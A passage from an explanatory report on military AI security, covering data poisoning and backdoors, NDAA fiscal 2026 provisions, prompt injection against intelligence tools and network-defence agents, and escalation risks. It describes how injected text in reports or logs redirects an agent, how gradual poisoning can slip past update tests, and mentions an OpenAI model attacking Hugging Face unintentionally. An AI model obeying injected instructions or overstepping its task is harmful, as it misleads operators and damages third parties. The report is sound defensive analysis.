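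Few people need access to change training data, and even fewer need to make changes alone. If every change requires a second person's approval, an attacker can't alter the data with one stolen password. The National Academies committee suggested keeping training and test data on separate networks from operations. It pointed out that an opponent who alters the test data can keep testers from properly covering an important situation. But permissions don't stop a person whose job is to supply the data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an opponent could infiltrate.

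Scanning covers the software around the model, much of which is open source and may include code that an opponent contributed. Scanners look for known flaws and suspicious instructions, but they miss flaws that nobody has reported. They should also examine model files, because some file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Other tools search the model itself for backdoors, for instance by looking for an unusually small pattern that makes the model put every picture in the same class. These tools can expose crude backdoors, but the 2022 proofs rule out a practical tool that finds every kind.

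When a model's history is doubtful, developers can discard its parameters and train a new one from a trusted source. This removes any tampering with the old parameters, including a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer, but if the poison is in the data, the new model will learn it again. Developers can instead keep training the suspect model on clean data, which takes less computing. In the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, this slowly weakened the backdoor, but at different rates for three ways of mixing in the poison, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about why. Armed forces can realistically retrain a small vision model but not a commercial language model of the kind Maven uses, for which they have to rely on the supplier's checks.

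Retraining in the field needs its own safeguards. Landscapes and tactics change, so armies want to update models with recent data, but the enemy controls part of what the sensors record. For example, the enemy might stage scenes that make the model half a percentage point worse at detecting one kind of launcher with each monthly update. If testers accept any version that is at most one point worse than the last, every update passes, and the model is six points worse after a year. Comparing each version with the original on a fixed set of pictures would catch this decline, but not a new trigger that is missing from those pictures.

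The safest course is not to retrain on such data, but then the model becomes outdated as conditions change. The National Academies committee called this "an inherent trade-off". A reasonable compromise might be to have analysts review new data before training and to keep the previous version of the model ready in case the new one behaves oddly.

### Zero trust, and the scene in front of the camera

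Conventional network security concentrates on the outer boundary and largely trusts whoever is inside. A zero-trust network verifies the identity and permissions of every user, device and data flow, wherever it is in the network. On a conventional network, an intruder who has stolen a drone mechanic's password might reach the training database. A zero-trust network also checks the device, requires a second proof of identity, and denies access because mechanics have no reason to edit training data.

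To introduce zero trust, engineers map which data go where and who needs them. They then divide the network into segments, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next, and replace long-lasting access passes with continuous checks. When the National Academies committee reported in 2023, the Pentagon was applying its zero-trust strategy only to enterprise systems, the general networks that run the organisation. The committee recommended extending it to every Air Force system that uses AI. In April 2026, US agencies published a guide to zero trust for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, according to the Pentagon chief information officer's *In the News* page (DoW CIO, 2026).

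The committee thought zero trust could cover "much, if not all" of the places where an opponent might attack an AI system, which seems too optimistic for any system with a camera. The same chapter acknowledges that sensors and public training data may lie outside the boundary that zero trust protects. Zero trust can be used to check that pictures came from the right camera and weren't altered on the way, but not that an object that looks like a truck is one. Of the eight points of attack on Bastian's slide, zero trust helps most with the database, the model and the link from the sensor.

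### What Congress ordered for 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, turned many of these concerns into legal duties in December 2025. The Pentagon already had some guidance, including its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025).

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection (text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction), and set standards for testing and monitoring. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), also reproduced by AGORA, covers the AI that the Pentagon buys. The secretary of defense must develop a security framework that covers data poisoning, insiders and theft, and then make contractors follow it. The strictest requirements,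 for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

The table also includes section 1515, on training, and section 1533, on assessing AI models. The entry for section 1515 comes from AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), and the entry for section 1533 from a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*.

| Section | Requirement | Deadline | Public sign of it by early December 2026 |
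|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 | None apparent |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 | None apparent |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | None apparent |
| 1513 | The security framework itself | None set | None apparent |
| 1515 | AI content in cybersecurity training | 18 December 2026 | Pentagon announced AI training for cyber staff in November |
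| 1533 | Standard framework for assessing AI models | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assessment of major AI systems in use | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The act doesn't require the Pentagon to publish any of the overdue documents, so the Pentagon may have delivered them privately. Outsiders can't tell whether a policy on poisoned data exists or whether anyone follows it.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on existing schemes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. But the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September officials were still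 going through contractors' suggestions for reform. The Pentagon could enforce the Section 1513 framework through other contract rules, but the certification scheme was the obvious route, and its future is now uncertain.

The section also requires the secretary to weigh better security against slower AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect speed to take priority, because the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". They also see a gap in section 1533, which counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a powerful targeting aid for a small specialist unit could be excluded.

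Some other provisions take effect more directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. The ban removes some suppliers that a hostile government could pressure, but it doesn't keep poisoned web pages out of an American model. The act also stops the Pentagon from abolishing certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a formal certification. Congress is considering further measures, including a Senate bill on security reporting by large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

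Progress is most visible on the training requirement. In November 2026 Mark Gorak, a Pentagon official responsible for the cyber workforce, said that AI would become "a fundamental requirement in training" for all cybersecurity roles (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Section 1515 is broader, covering the cybersecurity training of military personnel and civilian employees generally. Gorak also said that the cyber workforce of about 240,000 was 24,000 people short. The Pentagon will need many of the same specialists to check data, models and software.

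## Testing language models and AI agents in military use

A language model with clean training data and an honest supplier can still go wrong because of text it reads during use. Outsiders write some of the text in the reports that an intelligence tool reads and in the logs that a network-defence tool reads. An AI agent, a language model that can use other software and carry out several steps by itself, may act on that text.

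The US military already uses these systems widely. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI (models that produce text or images), had almost 1.7 million users by July, as Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and the uses GAO examined for *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report to Congress, included agents.

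### Many tasks and frequent changes

Language models are harder to test than a model that only identifies launchers. For the launcher model, testers can collect pictures with known answers and count the mistakes. An officer can ask a language model to translate a message, compare two routes or draft an order, and a good score on one task is weak evidence of how well the model does the others. Many tasks also have no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same reports may share hardly any sentences, so testers need people or another model to grade them, and graders make mistakes too.

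O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, argues that universities and companies test language models less rigorously than defence requires. She begins by listing the factors and conditions that affect performance, as a drone's testers would begin with distance and light.

The system also keeps changing. Maven switched to other companies' language models during the Iran war, and the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for new frontier models to be in use within 30 days of release. Even if the model stays the same, earlier test results may no longer hold after developers reword a tool's standing instructions or connect a new database. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" and wants assessment to continue after fielding.

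### A quiet harbour

In a prompt injection attack, an opponent puts an instruction in text that a language model will process, and the model follows it as if it came from the developers. For example, an intelligence tool might summarise 40 local reports about a harbour every morning, including some from a public forum. The software places the reports below the developers' instruction to summarise them accurately. An opponent posts a report containing a sentence that tells any program reading it to describe the harbour as quiet. The model treats that sentence as part of its instructions, and the summary describes a quiet harbour although the other 39 reports mention ships loading.

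An injected instruction would probably have more effect than an ordinary lie, because it can change how the model handles all the reports, including the true ones. A false report that the harbour is quiet is only one report in 40, and a careful summary would mention that it disagrees with the rest.

The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the reports as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the reports and train the model to ignore any instructions inside them. This helps, but the model's ability to separate its instructions from the reports is learned, so it can fail on unusual inputs.

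Databases once had a similar problem, when text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such separation and may never get a complete fix.

The opponent in this example never broke into a network or touched the model. A closed, classified network protects less against this kind of attack than against others, because intelligence staff deliberately bring in intercepted messages, captured documents and foreign news, much of it written by opponents.

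### How often injections succeed

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes the US AI Safety Institute's tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent did simulated office work, such as handling email and bank payments, and the testers hid malicious instructions in the data it read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team then designed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Because the model's output varies from run to run, the attacks' average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each task.

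Later models resist single attack attempts much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that used only attacks already known to be strong. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
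| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The measured figure is 63%, probably because some situations were easy to exploit and others withstood every attempt. Testers should therefore report results for each situation separately.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's answer to the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, most likely because the competition counted clumsy attempts, which the benchmark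 left out.

The setting in which a model is used can affect its vulnerability to attack more than the choice of model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts when the model was writing code. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

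Adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences, including all 12 that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

These tests used civilian tasks, and suppliers have since released newer models, so the figures don't show how often an injection would work on Maven. They suggest, however, that a low success rate per attempt is poor protection when an opponent can post a hundred reports with almost no effort.

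### What the Pentagon's test rules leave out

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI took effect on 9 December 2024. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods mature. Two years later, no revision or replacement appears to be public. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no newer operational test policy in mid-2026, but that is weak evidence because the log never listed the AI manual. A change may be coming, since the operational test office (DOT&E) promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" its policy, guidance and manuals.

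Despite the exclusion, language models must be tested, because the general instruction on operational testing covers all the systems the Pentagon acquires, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. Testers therefore must test a tool like Maven, but they have no agreed procedure for testing its language model.

They can still borrow from the manual. It requires survivability tests to include data poisoning, evasion, extraction and interrogation (questioning a system to get information out of it), though it doesn't name prompt injection. It also requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which matters at least as much for a language model as for a vision model.

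The Pentagon tests the products it buys. In August, it approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). But nobody can test a product in advance with every database and tool that units will later connect to it. The assessment framework that Congress ordered for June 2027 must include testing procedures, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

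Staff shortages may delay all of this. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* mentions recent cuts to the test workforce and says cyber test teams need more expertise in AI-based attack and defence.

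### Project Griffin and agents that defend networks

A summarising tool's mistakes pass through a human reader before anyone acts on them, but an agent can act on its own mistakes directly. The US Army's Project Griffin is a pilot programme for agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders faster than a person could. These agents would change firewall settings and patch vulnerable software, among other actions, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 applicants, for a combined $2.6 million, as Harper reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026). World Wide Technology will connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use.

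Army officials worry that these agents could make Army networks easier to attack. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," said Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber arm, in Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). An OpenAI model had recently attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. Sok called the incident a "reality check" and pointed out that adversaries would be trying to cause harm.

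Sok's concern is well founded. Network logs contain a lot of text that outsiders choose, such as file names, email subjects and web requests, so an intruder can use them to send text to a defending agent. An injection might make the agent ignore the intruder, or cut off a healthy server and so cause disruption itself.

The Army has asked for a complete record of every action the agents take, a setting that lets administrators decide how confident an agent must be before it responds, a "master kill switch" for pending actions, and an "undo" function. These controls are good at stopping and reversing wrong actions, but they are much weaker when an injection makes an agent do nothing, because there is then no action to stop or undo. An injection could also raise or lower the agent's stated confidence. Undoing a firewall change doesn't bring back data that left while the firewall was open.

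Army Cyber Command is building other agents more gradually. A task force trains them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network, and people check their work before letting them into the Army's real network. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank explained in Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that the command treats each agent like a human operator with narrow permissions and widens them as the agent learns. Eubank said in October that none had strayed so far. That record is encouraging about ordinary errors, but it is little evidence of how an agent would behave when someone is trying to mislead it, so widening permissions on that basis alone would be a mistake.

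### Limits that reduce the damage

Since nobody can reliably prevent injection, developers try to ensure that a successful one achieves little. Every limit costs some usefulness.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can read, but can't send, change or delete anything | An injection can't move files or issue orders | Staff carry out every step themselves |
| Only approved people and systems can write to its sources | Outsiders lose the easiest way in | The tool misses public and captured material, often the newest |
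| No tool has both secret data and a way to send data out | An injection can't leak secrets | Staff need two tools and must carry results between them |
| A person approves each serious action | The reviewer can refuse a harmful one | Responses are slower, and a reviewer with hundreds of requests may stop reading them |

The third limit addresses a demonstrated problem. In 2025 the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

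In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much a stricter design, called CaMeL, reduces the number of tasks an AI agent completes. One model receives only the user's request and writes out the steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden uses of it. On the simulated office tasks that the AI Safety Institute also used, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

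That seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent that can send messages or change settings. But CaMeL wouldn't have prevented the false summary in the harbour example, because it protects the choice of actions, and writing a summary was the action the user had asked for.

Requiring human approval for every action would defeat the purpose of Project Griffin's agents, which are supposed to be faster than people. A sensible compromise would let an agent disconnect one laptop for ten minutes without approval, but require a person to approve a firewall change that affects a whole base.

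### Operators who trust the machine too much

Several of these limits rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by giving students a simulated flying task. Everyone had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

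Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more trusting of AI.

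Neither experiment used language models or tested professional officers, who may do better with training or worse under fire. Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to make the problem worse, because fluent recommendations with precise coordinates look authoritative. They also warn that operators who don't know how a model fails may instead stop trusting it and work around it. Testers therefore need to measure whether operators reject bad advice and still accept good advice.

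### Testing one decision-support tool

A test of the harbour tool could go as follows:

1. List every source the tool reads, and who can write to each. Indirect routes count too, since a trusted ally's report may quote the public forum.
2. Copy the tool and its sources to an isolated network, and plant marked false reports there. Each one concerns an invented ship, so that the testers can trace it and nobody can mistake it for real intelligence. Some contain only a false claim, and others also contain text addressed to the model.
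3. Run the tool many times with and without the planted reports. Record how often it picks up a false report, and how often the report changes the final recommendation.
4. Give the recommendations to real operators with a normal workload, mixed with sound ones. Record how many bad recommendations they catch and how many good ones they wrongly reject.

Suppose the testers do 300 runs with text addressed to the model. The tool picks up the planted report in 240 of them, the recommendation changes in 36, and operators catch 27 of those. The other nine, or 3% of all runs, would have led to a bad decision. With only 300 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 5.6%.

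An opponent who made 50 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and operators who catch the first few will probably become suspicious. Even so, the calculation is a better guide to the risk than the 3% alone.

Comparing the two kinds of planted report helps testers decide what to fix. If plain lies change the recommendation almost as often as injected instructions do, separating instructions from data won't help much, and the tool needs to check claims against independent sources. If operators catch very little, a display that shows which reports support each recommendation might help. Testers can check this by repeating the fourth step with the display.

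A red team should also get time to adapt its reports to the tool, since doing so raised the success rate of the best attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. A new model or data source can change any of these numbers, so the testers should keep the isolated copy and repeat the runs before each update goes live.

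## How a manipulated system could lead to escalation

If an armed force acts on a false output and another government responds, the conflict may escalate. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses a standard definition, in which a conflict escalates when it becomes more intense or wider in scope and crosses a threshold that at least one side considers significant.

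### Five steps from a flaw to retaliation

Take the backdoor that makes the launcher-recognition model identify empty trucks as missile launchers. Five things have to happen before it provokes retaliation:

1. The weakness survives testing and remains in the fielded model.
2. An opponent exploits it during a crisis.
3. The operators accept the false output.
4. Their side acts on it in a way that another state can see.
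5. That state retaliates.

Different people can stop the chain of events at each step, but only foreign leaders can stop it at the last step, and they know the least about what went wrong.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an attack on the wrong aircraft. In inadvertent escalation, the act is deliberate, but those who ordered it don't realize that the other side will see it as an escalation. For example, an air force might bomb a radar station to protect its pilots, unaware that the enemy also uses the radar to watch for nuclear attack.

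Tighter control over weapons can prevent accidents, but it does little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the air force in this example hit its intended target. Johnson points out that one conflict can involve both accidental and inadvertent escalation. He also describes a case that does not fit neatly into either category, in which leaders deliberately use nuclear weapons because of a false warning.

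### A false warning of attack

A false warning is dangerous because leaders may believe they have only minutes to respond. False warnings occurred several times in the Cold War without any AI or attacker.

On 9 November 1979, computer screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack, as did screens at the headquarters of the US bomber force and at the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm any missiles.

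Software that simulated an attack was running as a test and somehow reached the live warning display. The same organisation repeats the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure.

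More false alarms followed in 1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent other headquarters a message listing 000 incoming missiles. In June, some of the zeroes turned into twos, so the message showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although the defense secretary told President Carter that NORAD couldn't make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

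During one false alarm, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told in a 3 a.m. call that 2,200 missiles were incoming. He was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) gives June 1980.

In 1983, a Soviet computerised warning system reported an apparent US missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the warning, judged it false and took the risk of not alerting his superiors (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). His superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows whether a report from him would have led to war.

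The American alarms ended because officers could compare the computer's message with separate sensors. This safeguard should also work against a manipulated AI system, as long as the sensors stay separate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing US early warning as semi-automated and says AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information. But if one model merged all the sensor data, an error in the model could affect everything on the screen, and officers would have nothing independent to compare it with.

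Political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to a National Security Archive summary, that the Cold War false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Unlike a chip that fails at random, an attacker can wait for a tense moment and choose a believable number of missiles for the system to report.

### Conventional AI behind a nuclear decision

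The United States and China stated jointly in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only who makes the decision, so leaders could still base that decision on false information from an AI system.

As Saltini points out, nuclear powers hesitate to use AI in the most critical parts of nuclear command and control but are adopting it widely in conventional systems, some of which feed information into nuclear decisions. An opponent could therefore mislead leaders without attacking the nuclear systems.

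Suppose leaders put the odds of an imminent attack at 1 to 1,000. A radar then picks up an ambiguous signal that is 20 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The odds rise to 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%, and the leaders would probably wait. Now suppose a corrupted recognition model had already shown the opponent's launchers leaving their bases, which raised the odds to 1 to 20. Although the radar works exactly as before, the same signal now takes the odds to 20 to 20, a probability of 50%, and the leaders have much more reason to believe it.

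Saltini describes two further dangers. If a state can deceive the systems that indirectly affect nuclear command, one side may be tempted to strike first. Attacks on highly networked conventional forces could also cause one failure after another, until a state can no longer deter a conventional attack and considers a limited nuclear strike as a last resort.

Her commentary gives no example of any of this happening, and the last scenario requires a very large military collapse. The connection between conventional and nuclear systems is easier to document. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for a joint command network uses AI to help commanders interpret information, and that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. This suggests that security reviewers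 should follow a conventional system's outputs to their final users before classifying the system as low-risk, though it doesn't mean that AI will issue nuclear warnings.

### The wrong target or the wrong country

A false identification can lead directly to a shot. This happened twice in the 2003 Iraq war with Patriot, a US Army air-defence system whose computer classifies objects on radar. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The strikes on the two aircraft killed three aircrew.

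The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several failures that combined:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them.
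- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, didn't reply. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed.
- The Patriot crew had no codes for a second identification method. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

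Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already exposed the underlying problem, that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers didn't fully fix this in later software, and crew training didn't include the warning. Finding a flaw in testing therefore makes a system safer only if somebody fixes it or tells the operators about it.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, probably because the three teams relied on similar equipment and training. An AI system can create the same false confidence when several units check one another's work with copies of one model.

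Neither shootdown caused a wider conflict, because the victims were allies who could investigate together. The same was true in March 2026, when Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15s. Both governments called it friendly fire, and New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) noted that the cause was still unknown. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival or neutral country, its government might have assumed the attack was deliberate.

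An incident in the spring of 2026 came closer to involving a rival. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military planned a response to a US intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered that the report, which an analyst had produced with the help of AI, was false. One source said the incident "almost started a war", but Keating cautions that the published account doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI.

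Commanders were planning the boarding, so it would not have been an accident, but it could have led to inadvertent escalation if they had underestimated China's reaction. An enemy could try to produce the same result on purpose by planting false reports where an intelligence tool will process them.

The US might have struggled to convince Beijing afterwards that a chatbot was to blame. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报), mentions social media users who accused the US military of blaming AI for its own intelligence failures. They compared the case with the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

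### Doubt about one's own sensors

Discovering a weakness can be destabilising even if nobody has exploited it. Suppose an army learns that its recognition model can miss launchers carrying a certain marking. Its officers don't know how long the weakness has existed or whether the opponent knows about it, so they can no longer trust a map that shows no launchers. If they fear losing their own missiles in a surprise attack, they may move the missiles out of their bases or raise their alert level. The opponent sees these preparations and starts its own. Each side may then feel pressure to strike while its missiles and sensors are still intact.

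*Adversarial Attacks*, a short analysis written for Canada's defence department and armed forces, argues that analysts can probably identify and correct one manipulated image, but that many such images over a long period could damage trust in a whole intelligence system.

Strategists call the temptation to use weapons before the enemy destroys them "use it or lose it" pressure, and Johnson gives it a central place in his account of AI and inadvertent escalation. He starts from the work of Barry Posen, who studied how a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone planning it. Posen identified three main causes, and Johnson argues that AI could make each of them worse:

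- States often can't tell whether an opponent's weapons are for defence or attack. AI that helps to find mobile launchers and submarines may look like preparation for destroying a nuclear force, whatever its owner intends.
- Information in war is confused and incomplete. AI adds more data, faster decisions and new means of deception.
- Military plans often favour early attacks deep in enemy territory. These may hit command centres and radars that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

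Johnson argues that what an opponent believes about such a capability matters more than whether it would work. He notes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate US military AI, sometimes because they use outdated or inaccurate figures. A recognition model that does badly in tests could therefore still frighten an opponent who thinks it works.

His argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that some of the effects he describes are untested in a nuclear crisis. In *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson later used fictional clashes between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait to show how AI-enabled weapons might speed up escalation. Such scenarios can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is.

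Johnson also argues that better recognition by AI could prevent false alarms, especially in countries without advanced satellites and radars. It might help China, for example, to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one. This benefit depends on the model being secure, because leaders who have learned to trust it to rule out threats would be easier to deceive.

Doubt can also make people more careful, as when Petrov did nothing because he distrusted his computer. A government can risk waiting if it's confident that enough of its forces would survive a first strike, so doubt about sensors is probably most dangerous for states with small or exposed nuclear forces.

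### Malfunction or attack?

A government that sees a rival do something threatening has to decide whether it was intentional. Five days after the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had probably learned of it from American newspapers. According to the National Security Archive, it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already detected the alert. If it had, Soviet officers would have seen fighters and a nuclear command aircraft take off for no apparent reason. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether a false US alert could set off a Soviet one, and a US defence official would not rule it out.

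Even the explanation caused friction. The Carter administration's reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a senior State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting. The Soviet government replied that it was not satisfied.

A malfunction is easier to mistake for sabotage when the other side regularly breaks into networks. Suppose fog causes a recognition model to miss an incoming drone, and investigators find a foreign intruder in the same network. The intruder was only copying documents, but the investigators may conclude that the intrusion disabled the model, and their government may treat ordinary spying as the start of an attack.

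Mistaking an attack for an ordinary fault gives the attacker more time. If a model starts to miss launchers after an intruder has altered it, technicians may blame dirty lenses or a change of season and leave the intruder in the network. The army would then enter the next crisis with a model that the enemy can disable.

Investigators may not be able to establish quickly why a system failed. NORAD could not replicate its 1979 failure even though it owned the computers and had no reason to suspect sabotage. With a learned model, investigators also have to examine the training data, the parameters and everything the sensors recorded, while leaders may want an answer within minutes. A hotline can help a government explain a malfunction, but only if the government knows that one occurred and the other side believes the explanation.

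### Automated systems that react to each other

Two automated systems can escalate a situation even if each works as its designers intended. SpaceNews reported that a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16 in March 2003, two days after the Tornado was lost. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes what appears to be the same encounter, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar. The jet and the battery were on the same side and had human crews, yet the battery's mistaken lock-on led the jet to attack.

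A simple model with invented numbers shows why testers might miss this danger. Let A's software answer every increase in B's alert level with an increase a times as large, and let B's software answer A's increases with increases b times as large. If a false alarm raises A's alert level by one unit, the eventual total increase on A's side is

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab), if ab is less than 1

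With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, ab is 0.72 and A's alert level rises by about 3.6 units before it settles. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.9, ab is 1.08, so each increase is 8% larger than the last and the alert level never settles. After 30 rounds, the increases are about ten times as large as at the start. Leaders have a month to intervene before then if each round takes a day, but only half an hour if each takes a minute.

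A's testers can measure a but not b, because b depends on the opponent's secret software. A system could therefore pass every test and still be unstable against a particular opponent. The model only illustrates the mechanism, because real governments don't respond in fixed proportions and people can interrupt the cycle. Fujimoto and Benz consider the speed and unpredictability of military AI a new source of escalation. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during such a spiral.

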